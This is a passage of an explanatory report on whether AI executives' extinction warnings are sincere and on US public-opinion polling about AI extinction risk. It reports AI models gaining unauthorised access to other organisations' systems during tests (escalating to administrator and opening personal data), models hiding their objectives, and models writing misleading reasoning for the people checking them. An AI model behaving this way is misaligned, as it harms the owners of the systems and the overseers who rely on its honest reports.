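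Altman talked less about catastrophe once he had products to sell, which is the opposite of what you would expect if fear sold AI products. In late 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only drawback he specified was disruption to the labour market. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay the following month, partly to correct his reputation as a "doomer".

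This counts against the advertising theory, but it raises another doubt about Altman. If he softened his language when OpenAI needed investors and feared regulators, his renewed alarm in September 2026 may also have suited the company, which was then answering for the Hugging Face breach. Amodei's warnings have been steadier, so his early record is better evidence of what he believes now.

### Most technology chiefs play the danger down

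The journalist Garrison Lovely argues that Big Tech did not invent the fear of extinction, because more of its chiefs would spread that fear if it served their companies. In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Lovely found that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to have explicitly called AI an existential risk. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, while its chief, Huang, was telling a journalist that AI was no different from a microwave oven.

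Fear can also be bad for an established company. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him in 2014, hoping he would tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Lovely's argument works well against the claim that the whole industry is conspiring, but less well against the claim that the warnings are a strategy that suits one young company. Anthropic has to distinguish itself from larger competitors, and it does so partly by being the company that takes the danger seriously. That reputation attracts staff. Jacob Coxon, who later resigned in protest, joined because of it, according to the website The State of AI.

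### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company offers shares to the American public, it has to file a prospectus that lists "risk factors", the things that could hurt the investment. Investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. The State of AI argues that this makes Anthropic's prospectus better evidence of sincerity than its earlier warnings, which had little downside for the company and helped its brand.

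Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by Musk's SpaceX. Many of the risks are routine, such as losing key staff or running into regulatory obstacles. Anthropic also warns that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, while its customers can cut their usage quickly.

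The sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing that made headlines is more cautious than the headlines were. Anthropic wrote that people "within our organization" and elsewhere had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company didn't say in that sentence whether it shares the concern, and it gave no estimate like Amodei's 25 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

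Legal liability also makes that sentence weaker evidence than it appears. Shareholders tend to sue over dangers a company left out and seldom over dangers it exaggerated. Amodei and others at Anthropic had already talked about extinction in public, so its lawyers would have found it hard to justify omitting it.

The specific facts in the filing are more revealing, because Anthropic could get into serious trouble if they were false. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals other than their assigned tasks.

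Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people make chemical or biological weapons. In 2025 several AI companies had said only that they couldn't rule this out. Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly do its safety research and have become better at hiding their objectives, and that it may therefore become worse at measuring how well aligned they are. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

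Investors bought the shares despite the warnings, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The rise doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

Warning investors about extinction is fairly harmless to an AI company. Extinction would wipe out every other investment too, so it gives an investor no reason to choose shares in a supermarket chain over shares in Anthropic. The warning also suggests that Anthropic's technology is extremely powerful. But a break-in by one of Anthropic's models would lead to lawsuits that hurt Anthropic and not the supermarket. A company using fear to sell shares would therefore emphasise extinction and say little about its own security failures, whereas Anthropic came closer to doing the reverse.

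In its prospectus, Anthropic marketed itself as the solution to the danger. In a letter to investors, its founders called it a "deeply values-driven organization" that exists largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In an earlier draft, however, Anthropic admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and stressed that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

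Anthropic's founders have more freedom to act on their fears than most chief executives. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose. A special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that generally go to stockholders. Outside investors who object to a slowdown can sell their shares, but they can't easily outvote the founders.

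### Rules that shut out rivals, and harms that are already here

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics who accuse large AI developers of this say they exaggerate the danger so that governments will impose rules too expensive for small companies to follow.

The large developers have often fought such rules instead, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with California's safety bill in 2024. The bill is an imperfect test, because it covered only very expensive models and would have spared most small companies anyway. But it is hard to see the three companies as campaigning for heavy regulation.

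Anthropic's record is mixed. It wants state safety laws to apply at a lower computing threshold, which would cover more competitors but also many of its own models.

Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic makes regulatory capture less plausible. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of lobbying against independent agencies, compulsory safety plans, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs. It also accuses co-founder Jack Clark of falsely claiming that New York's AI safety bill would hurt small companies. If these accusations are accurate, Anthropic was trying to weaken regulation, not use it to crush small rivals. That would also be odd behaviour for people who think strong rules are urgent.

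Karpf's narrower objection, that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, fits the record better. Karpf would rather the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, held AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

The idea that the warnings are meant as a distraction fits Anthropic poorly. Amodei has warned loudly about job losses, and the company's prospectus covers phishing, misinformation, state surveillance and the concentration of wealth as well as extinction. Nor has talk of extinction taken people's minds off nearer problems. Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and datacentres, and the fear of extinction has added to their complaints, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Sincere warnings could still take up time that legislators would otherwise spend on fraud or unemployment,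 but that wouldn't show that the warnings were meant to distract.

### What employees say

Employees usually own shares or expect to receive some, so they also gain if fear makes their company look powerful. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, gave up that incentive when he resigned on 8 September 2026, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

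In his resignation post, Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and wrote that many executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press but "express fear privately" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). If the warnings were for show, one would expect more fear in public than in private. Coxon didn't name the executives, so readers have to take his word for it, but others have described something similar. An unnamed employee at a leading AI company, after many very private conversations, told Lovely that the concern usually seemed genuine. The journalist Kevin Roose found that dread was a dominant theme at Anthropic when he visited in 2023. In a passage quoted by Willison, he compared himself to a food writer whose hosts would talk only about food poisoning.

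Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he didn't accuse them of faking it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Some readers took this for a blunder and others for "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. The blunder is easier to believe, because Hubinger had just denied that Anthropic knows how to handle the danger, and its appeal to customers and recruits depends on being the company that does.

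In July, a larger group of 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and senior researchers at Google signed. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI business, also signed, although Zuckerberg later argued against a coordinated slowdown.

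The signatories work for competitors, so they can't all have been promoting the same company. But they risked little by signing, especially when their own bosses had signed too. The statement also doesn't mention extinction, so the signatures show widespread concern about the pace of AI but not how many signatories share Hubinger's estimate.

In November, employees' fears about unreleased models became public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. They also said that the models are hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people checking. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others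 want to stop training new models.

These sources are all anonymous, so readers can't tell how many are current employees, how many have seen the models, or who owns shares. A report that a company's models are too powerful to release is also very good advertising, and this one appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. But the sources also said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which is bad publicity for the companies. Through spokespeople, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

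Coxon says many executives are more frightened than they admit, whereas several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. Both accounts could be true, but of different executives. An executive could also be frightened of superintelligence in general and still be too relaxed about the model his company is testing.

### Sincere concern and the right to decide

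Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, though he doesn't trust Altman or Musk in the same way. He still thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, and points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". His main conclusion is that AI executives shouldn't set the pace of their own industry, whether or not their fears are sincere.

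Executives can fairly reply that they know things about their models that officials don't. That is a reason to make them share what they know and to listen to their advice, but it doesn't give them authority over people who would bear the risk and didn't choose these executives. By November, Amodei himself was asking for a law that would let the government block training.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the November text that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company", is more hostile. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests. They also reject what they call its attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good".

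The signatories disagree about AI itself. They include Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. They could sign the same text because it accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy without saying how likely a catastrophe is. The Center for AI Safety, which was also behind the 2023 extinction statement, clearly doesn't think the danger was invented for marketing. A few signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company.

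### What can be inferred about belief

It is reasonable to infer that Amodei, Hubinger and many of their colleagues think AI could cause a catastrophe. Marketing alone doesn't explain Amodei's early work on safety, the reports of private fear or Coxon's decision to leave before he received his shares. The case for Altman's sincerity is weaker, because his language has often changed in ways that suited OpenAI.

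We can't tell from this evidence how large a risk the executives believe in, or how much they would give up to reduce it. Amodei's 25 percent could be a considered estimate or just a way of saying that the danger is serious. The pauses and withdrawn promises of 2026 fit a range of beliefs.

A sincere warning can also be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer may have been sincere, but he was wrong about the timing.

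Motives matter more for a different belief, that the danger is real and one's own company should build the technology anyway. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold its shares. Almost all of that value depends on the company continuing to build AI. Its founders may hold this belief as honestly as they fear AI. But people are good at persuading themselves of things that make them rich, and an outsider can't detect that by asking whether they are sincere.

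## How many people think AI could threaten humanity?

In autumn 2026 about a third of Americans told pollsters that AI posed a high or significant risk of destroying humanity, and nearly three quarters were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. Both figures can be right because the pollsters asked different questions. Where a pollster repeated a question word for word, about the same share of people were worried in spring 2026 as three years earlier.

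### The main polls of 2026

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, in which 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That total includes 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, 11 percent were not concerned at all, and about 2 percent had no opinion.

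Three weeks later, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos published a poll in which 33 percent of people saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). That is less than half the previous figure. More people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 percent), eliminate many jobs (65 percent), leave people unable to make their own decisions (62 percent) or increase economic inequality (54 percent).

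Another figure that made headlines, 63 percent, comes from a poll that Politico published on 16 September. Public First, a London polling company, asked 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The figure combines the 17 percent who called the risk almost certain, the 20 percent who called it significant and the 26 percent who called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

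The 63 percent is the share of respondents in those three groups combined. A hasty reader could mistake it for a probability, because Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) introduced the poll as one about "the odds that AI will lead to the extinction of humanity". Landymore (2026) rounded the number up to two thirds in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but two fifths of the people this title describes as terrified had called the risk moderate. Landymore also reports that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, so the remaining 15 percent presumably saw a small risk or had no opinion.

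Two other polls were taken before the summer's loss-of-control incidents. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how worried they were that AI would bring about the end of the human race. Eighteen percent were very concerned, 27 percent somewhat concerned, 22 percent not very concerned and 16 percent not at all concerned, while 18 percent weren't sure. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine *The Argument* said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The 25 percent in the title excludes the few who also rank AI among the most important issues.

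| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI will end the human race | 18% very, 27% somewhat concerned |
| *The Argument* (Jain) | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico and Public First (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
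| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos | Released 21 October | Adults in Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

The three autumn polls are much closer together if we count only the strongest answers and leave out the milder ones included in the headline figures. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent of adults were "very concerned", while 37 percent in the Politico poll called the risk significant or almost certain, and 33 percent in the ABC poll called it high. So roughly a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously.

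This agreement may be partly a coincidence. Someone can be very concerned about extinction without thinking the risk is high. The three polls also used separate samples, so we don't know whether the same kind of person gave the strong answer each time. In April, YouGov's "very concerned" share was 18 percent, less than half of Quinnipiac's, and events over the summer may explain only part of that gap.

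### Concern is not the same as likelihood

An imaginary respondent thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity, as the typical AI researcher did in 2023. She can tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, since a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is alarming. She would tell *The Argument* that extinction isn't likely. She probably wouldn't call it a high risk in ABC's poll either, because the pollsters have just asked her about hacking, which she thinks is almost certain. The same belief puts her in the 73 percent but not in the 27 or 33 percent.

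YouGov's question is ambiguous in another way. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that respondents can take "how concerned are you" to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Its own polling therefore asked about daily worry separately, and 72 percent of adults said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

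Quinnipiac's question also describes a less certain and less severe danger than YouGov's. An AI system that "could potentially threaten" human survival might never do so, and people could survive if it did, whereas YouGov asked about AI that *will* end the human race. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but that governments would stop it in time could reasonably tell Quinnipiac they are concerned and tell YouGov they are not.

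People concerned about human survival may fear human misuse of AI as well as rogue machines. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Still, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Some of Quinnipiac's 73 percent may therefore be thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus, and others of superintelligence.

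In another 2026 survey, YouGov asked about "a technology", rather than AI specifically, ending the human race, and 41 percent were very or somewhat concerned. That is slightly fewer than the 45 percent who were concerned about AI in April. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the broader question should have produced a clearly higher figure, because it covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. Like the AI researchers whom AI Impacts asked about loss of control in 2023, the public seems to worry more about a danger when someone names it.

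### "Not sure", "moderate" and other choices

Eighteen percent of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", compared with about 2 percent who gave Quinnipiac no opinion. If a pollster doesn't offer that choice, undecided people tend to pick a side. Leaving out everyone without an opinion raises YouGov's concerned group from 45 to 54 percent and Quinnipiac's from 73 to 74 percent, which shrinks the gap between them from 28 points to 20. This assumes the undecided would split like everyone else, which may be wrong. Even on that assumption, the wording, the summer's events and differences between the samples would account for most of the gap.

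Politico's poll included a "moderate" option in the middle of the scale, which attracts both people who have a mild opinion and people who have hardly thought about the matter. Because 26 percent chose it, the results can be reported as most Americans seeing a risk (63 percent, including the moderate group) or as most not seeing a significant one (37 percent do). Quinnipiac offered no middle option, so people without strong feelings had to call themselves "somewhat" or "not so" concerned.

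People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, especially if they know little about the subject. The clearest sign is YouGov's survey for Yahoo, conducted between 23 and 27 October 2025. According to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025), 53 percent of 1,770 adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But 61 percent also said AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent said it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it.

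Those last two groups add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of the sample must have called both statements likely. A few may have had a consistent view, for example that millions of AI agents could be uncontrollable without being smarter than people. Others may have used "somewhat likely" for anything with a fair chance of happening. But many probably agreed with each statement just because it sounded plausible, and some of the 53 percent probably did the same. The 63 percent here is a separate result from Politico's 63 percent, which is about the destruction of humanity, not control.

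In a May 2023 Ipsos poll, which the Center for AI Safety cited that year, 61 percent of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say*. This poll has a similar weakness, because a person who thinks a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely can agree that AI *could* threaten civilisation. The Reuters headline also leaves out the "could".

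Rethink Priorities (2023) tested a change of wording more carefully in June 2023. It asked 2,407 adults both whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and whether they supported it, in random order. Fifty-nine percent agreed, 26 percent disagreed and 12 percent were neutral. When asked about support, 58 percent were in favor, 22 percent were opposed and 18 percent were neutral. The choice of verb therefore made little difference to the size of the majority. But both versions invited people to endorse a statement that famous scientists had signed, so the result can't rule out a general tendency to say yes.

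### When people have to choose

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine possible causes was to drive humanity extinct. Forty-four percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 25 percent thought the same of an alien invasion. About a quarter of the public will apparently call almost any listed catastrophe "somewhat likely", so the 44 percent probably includes many people who don't particularly fear AI.

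Polls produce much lower figures when people have to choose between dangers. The same month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 4 percent picked AI, compared with 42 percent who picked nuclear war and 8 percent who picked a pandemic. Climate change and an asteroid impact also came ahead of AI.

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three causes from a longer list. Sixteen percent chose "robots / artificial intelligence", 55 percent chose nuclear war, and 2 percent chose an alien invasion. AI was therefore eight times as common an answer as an alien invasion, but less than twice as common when people rated each cause separately. Limiting the number of choices seems to filter out most of the people who would say yes to anything.

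YouGov's respondents in 2025 were four times as likely to pick AI as Rethink Priorities' respondents in 2023, partly because they could pick up to three causes instead of one. They made about 208 choices per 100 people, and 16 of those, or 8 percent, were for AI. That is twice Rethink Priorities' figure, but even the doubling is doubtful because the two surveys listed different causes.

People who picked nuclear war don't necessarily dismiss the risk from AI, and neither do researchers whose biggest worry is something else. The 4 percent is best understood as the share who considered AI the biggest threat in spring 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for less than six months.

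The time limit in a question also affects the answers. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll found that 9 percent of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. YouGov's figure of 44 percent that month came from a question with no deadline, so it included people thinking of a danger many generations away.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked adults to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean estimate was 26 percent and the median was 15 percent, but the most common answer was only about 1 percent, and an estimated 13 percent of adults would have answered exactly zero. A minority of very high answers raised the mean, as it did among AI researchers. The public's median was three times the 5 percent that researchers gave that year, even though the researchers' question also covered permanent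 disempowerment. Most people rarely express beliefs as percentages, and Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not grasp what different probabilities imply, so the gap doesn't prove that the public is better informed about the danger or more easily frightened.

Some people may also hide what they believe. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to guess how many Americans would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. Their average guess was 18 percent and the median was 13 percent, but only 9 percent said they believed it themselves. Perhaps some were embarrassed to admit it, or they overestimated other people's fear. The results are consistent with either explanation.

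### Volunteers and random samples

Pollsters find their respondents in different ways. YouGov selects people from a panel of volunteers and weights their answers to match the adult population on traits such as age, sex, education and past vote. Rethink Priorities recruited volunteers through Prolific, an online research service, and adjusted the results statistically. Ipsos invites randomly chosen households to join its KnowledgePanel, and Quinnipiac normally phones random numbers.

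A random sample is in principle more trustworthy than a weighted sample of volunteers, because weighting can correct only for characteristics the pollster knows about. People who volunteer for online surveys may follow technology news more closely than others of the same age and education, and a few click through the questions without reading them. Rethink Priorities checked whether heavy internet users had distorted its June 2023 results and found little or no difference, but online polls of volunteers still can't reach people who are almost never online.

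Sampling can't be the main reason the autumn 2026 polls disagree, though. The highest figure (Quinnipiac's) and the lowest (ABC's) both come from pollsters who use random samples, while the online Politico poll falls between them. The way people answer may matter more, since telling a phone interviewer you have no opinion is harder than clicking "not sure".

Pollsters' published margins of error account for chance in sampling, but not for the choice of question. Public First gave a margin of 2.2 percentage points for its 63 percent result, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 61 to 65 percent. A different question could easily have moved the result by 20 points.

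### Did fear rise after September 2026?

The best-known polls of Americans asked different questions about AI, so their results don't show a trend. In May 2023, 61 percent agreed that AI could threaten civilisation. In October 2025, 53 percent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In September 2026, 73 percent were concerned about human survival, and in October 2026, 33 percent believed there was a high risk of extinction. The last two polls were three weeks apart, and the 40-point gap between them reflects the different questions they asked.

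Measuring a trend requires asking the same question each time, and Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable data on attitudes to AI are rare. YouGov has asked about concern that AI could end the human race since spring 2023. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports the answers of 20,810 adults on 3 April, and YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two results for 2025.

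| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

A survey of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so a change between two surveys has to exceed about 5.5 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall between 2023 and 2024 exceeded that threshold, the rise in spring 2025 barely did, and the difference between June 2025 and April 2026 did not. Fear of extinction therefore faded after the first wave of publicity about ChatGPT and then returned to its old level, during three years in which AI became much more capable.

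There is less evidence from after the summer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, probably published in September 2026 judging by YouGov's article numbering, compares a newer survey with one from 2023. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45 to 44 percent. The rise among liberals is much too large to be chance. If about a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else changed their mind, it would raise the national figure by about 5 points.

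But we can't tell how much of the rise came after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slower pace that month. Democrats, who overlap heavily with liberals, were already at 52 percent in April. The Hugging Face breach happened in between, as did months of argument over datacentres and jobs.

Two polls from late September suggest different trends in public concern about AI. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on interviews conducted for *The Economist* between 18 and 21 September. Neither result is specifically about extinction. Worry about AI appears to have grown in 2026, mostly on the political left, but the evidence doesn't establish a sudden rise in the fear of extinction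 after September.

### Party, age, sex and experience with AI

Americans now split along party lines on this question more than they did in 2023. In the October ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. In YouGov's September poll for *The Economist*, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

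One likely reason for the gap between liberals and conservatives is that Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax in September, and many people take their cue from politicians they support. But the gap opened because liberals became more worried, not because conservatives became less worried. Landymore reports that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to give the most pessimistic answer, that it is almost certain AI could wipe us out.

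The format of a question can reverse the party difference. When YouGov let people choose up to three causes of extinction in August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI. Fifty-six percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, which left many Democrats with only two other choices. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, when an estimated 6 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats put AI first.

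Concern varies little with age. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 43 percent of adults under 45 were very or somewhat concerned, as were 48 percent of those aged 45 to 64 and 44 percent of those over 64. These differences are within the margin of error, which was 7 to 9 points because each age group contained only 200 to 300 people. Younger people do seem more likely to believe that extinction could happen. In August 2025, 21 percent of those under 30 chose AI as a likely cause, compared with 11 percent of those over 64, and Rethink Priorities also found in 2023 that this belief declined with age.

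Men and women were almost equally concerned in April 2026, at 45 and 46 percent. People with and without college degrees differed more in how definite their views were than in whether they were concerned. Twenty-two percent of people without a degree weren't sure, compared with 10 percent of graduates, and graduates were more likely to be not concerned at all (21 percent, compared with 13 percent). Twenty-seven percent of Hispanic respondents and 25 percent of Black respondents were very concerned, compared with 14 percent of white respondents, but YouGov interviewed only about 150 people in each of the first two groups.

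Knowing a person's age, sex and politics barely helps predict how worried they are about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decisions, found that demographics explained 8 percent of the differences in people's general concern about AI, and that political alignment had no significant effect. Its measure covered many kinds of worry, so the result doesn't contradict the newer party gap over extinction.

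At least in the early surveys, people with more experience of AI were more afraid of it. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36 percent of all adults. But regular users are also more hopeful. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51 percent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26 percent of all adults.

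The surveys don't show that using AI causes fear, though it may convince people that AI is powerful enough to be both useful and dangerous, which is roughly what Amodei and Altman believe. People who follow the subject closely are more likely both to try the tools and to have heard the warnings, and frequent users in 2023 were an unusual group of early enthusiasts. By 2026 far more people were using AI, yet overall concern was almost exactly what it had been in 2023, so using AI evidently isn't enough to make people afraid.

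## How much does the fear matter to people, and what do they want done?

In early summer 2026, 27 percent of American voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. *The Argument* put both questions to the same voters, so the gap can't come from differences between samples. People can believe that AI is likely to cause extinction and still consider other issues more important.

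Jain reports that 25 percent of voters expected extinction without ranking AI among their top issues. That leaves about 2 percent who did both, and about 4 percent who ranked AI highly without expecting extinction. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than others to make AI a top issue. Roughly 7 percent of them did (2 of 27), compared with 5 percent of everyone else (4 of 73), and rounding in the published figures could account for the whole difference. Most voters who prioritised AI presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

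### Why people who expect extinction rank other issues higher

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in their poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022.

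If people rank AI low because the danger seems remote, they should rank it higher after a harm that ordinary people can see. People who expect very powerful AI soon should also rank it higher than people who expect it in fifty years. But 49 percent of the 2,000 adults surveyed for the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) already thought developers would build superhuman AI within five years.

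People may also feel powerless. CBS News (2026) found in May that 67 percent of adults doubted the government would act on AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026) that people relate to the film *Terminator*, but that he could do nothing to control AI. If many people think like him, AI should rise in the rankings once a candidate or a law offers a believable way to reduce the danger.

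Voters have a more specific reason to ignore AI when they choose a candidate. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, asked adults which party would handle AI better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 39 percent trusted neither. Most of the rest trusted both equally. More than half of adults therefore had no preferred party on AI, so the issue couldn't help them decide between the two.

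Powerlessness is less convincing as a complete explanation, because people give high rankings to other issues they can't control. An individual voter can do as little about the war in Iran as about superintelligence, yet the war came near the top of every ranking that autumn.

A third possibility is that the belief is shallow. Somebody who calls extinction "likely" only because a pollster suggested it has no reason to put it ahead of paying the rent. The evidence on wording in the previous section makes this plausible for a good part of the 27 percent. Shallow belief would explain why expecting extinction made so little difference to voters' priorities, but so would thinking it remote or feeling powerless to prevent it. A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by interviewing the same people twice, a month or two apart. Shallow answers would often change. If someone's answer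 stayed the same, the pollster could ask when they expected the disaster and whether they thought anyone could prevent it.

The limit of two issues may also hide real concern, because a voter who chooses grocery prices and medical bills can't also choose AI, however much she fears it. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, conducted from 8 to 12 October, people could name more than two issues as important to their vote, and 35 percent included AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) lists the other results as 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the Iran war.

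The share who care about AI is nearly six times as large without the limit. But on average people applied the label to more than three of these five issues, and AI still came last. AI matters to perhaps a third of Americans when they vote, but very few consider it one of their most pressing concerns.

### Did AI become more important after September?

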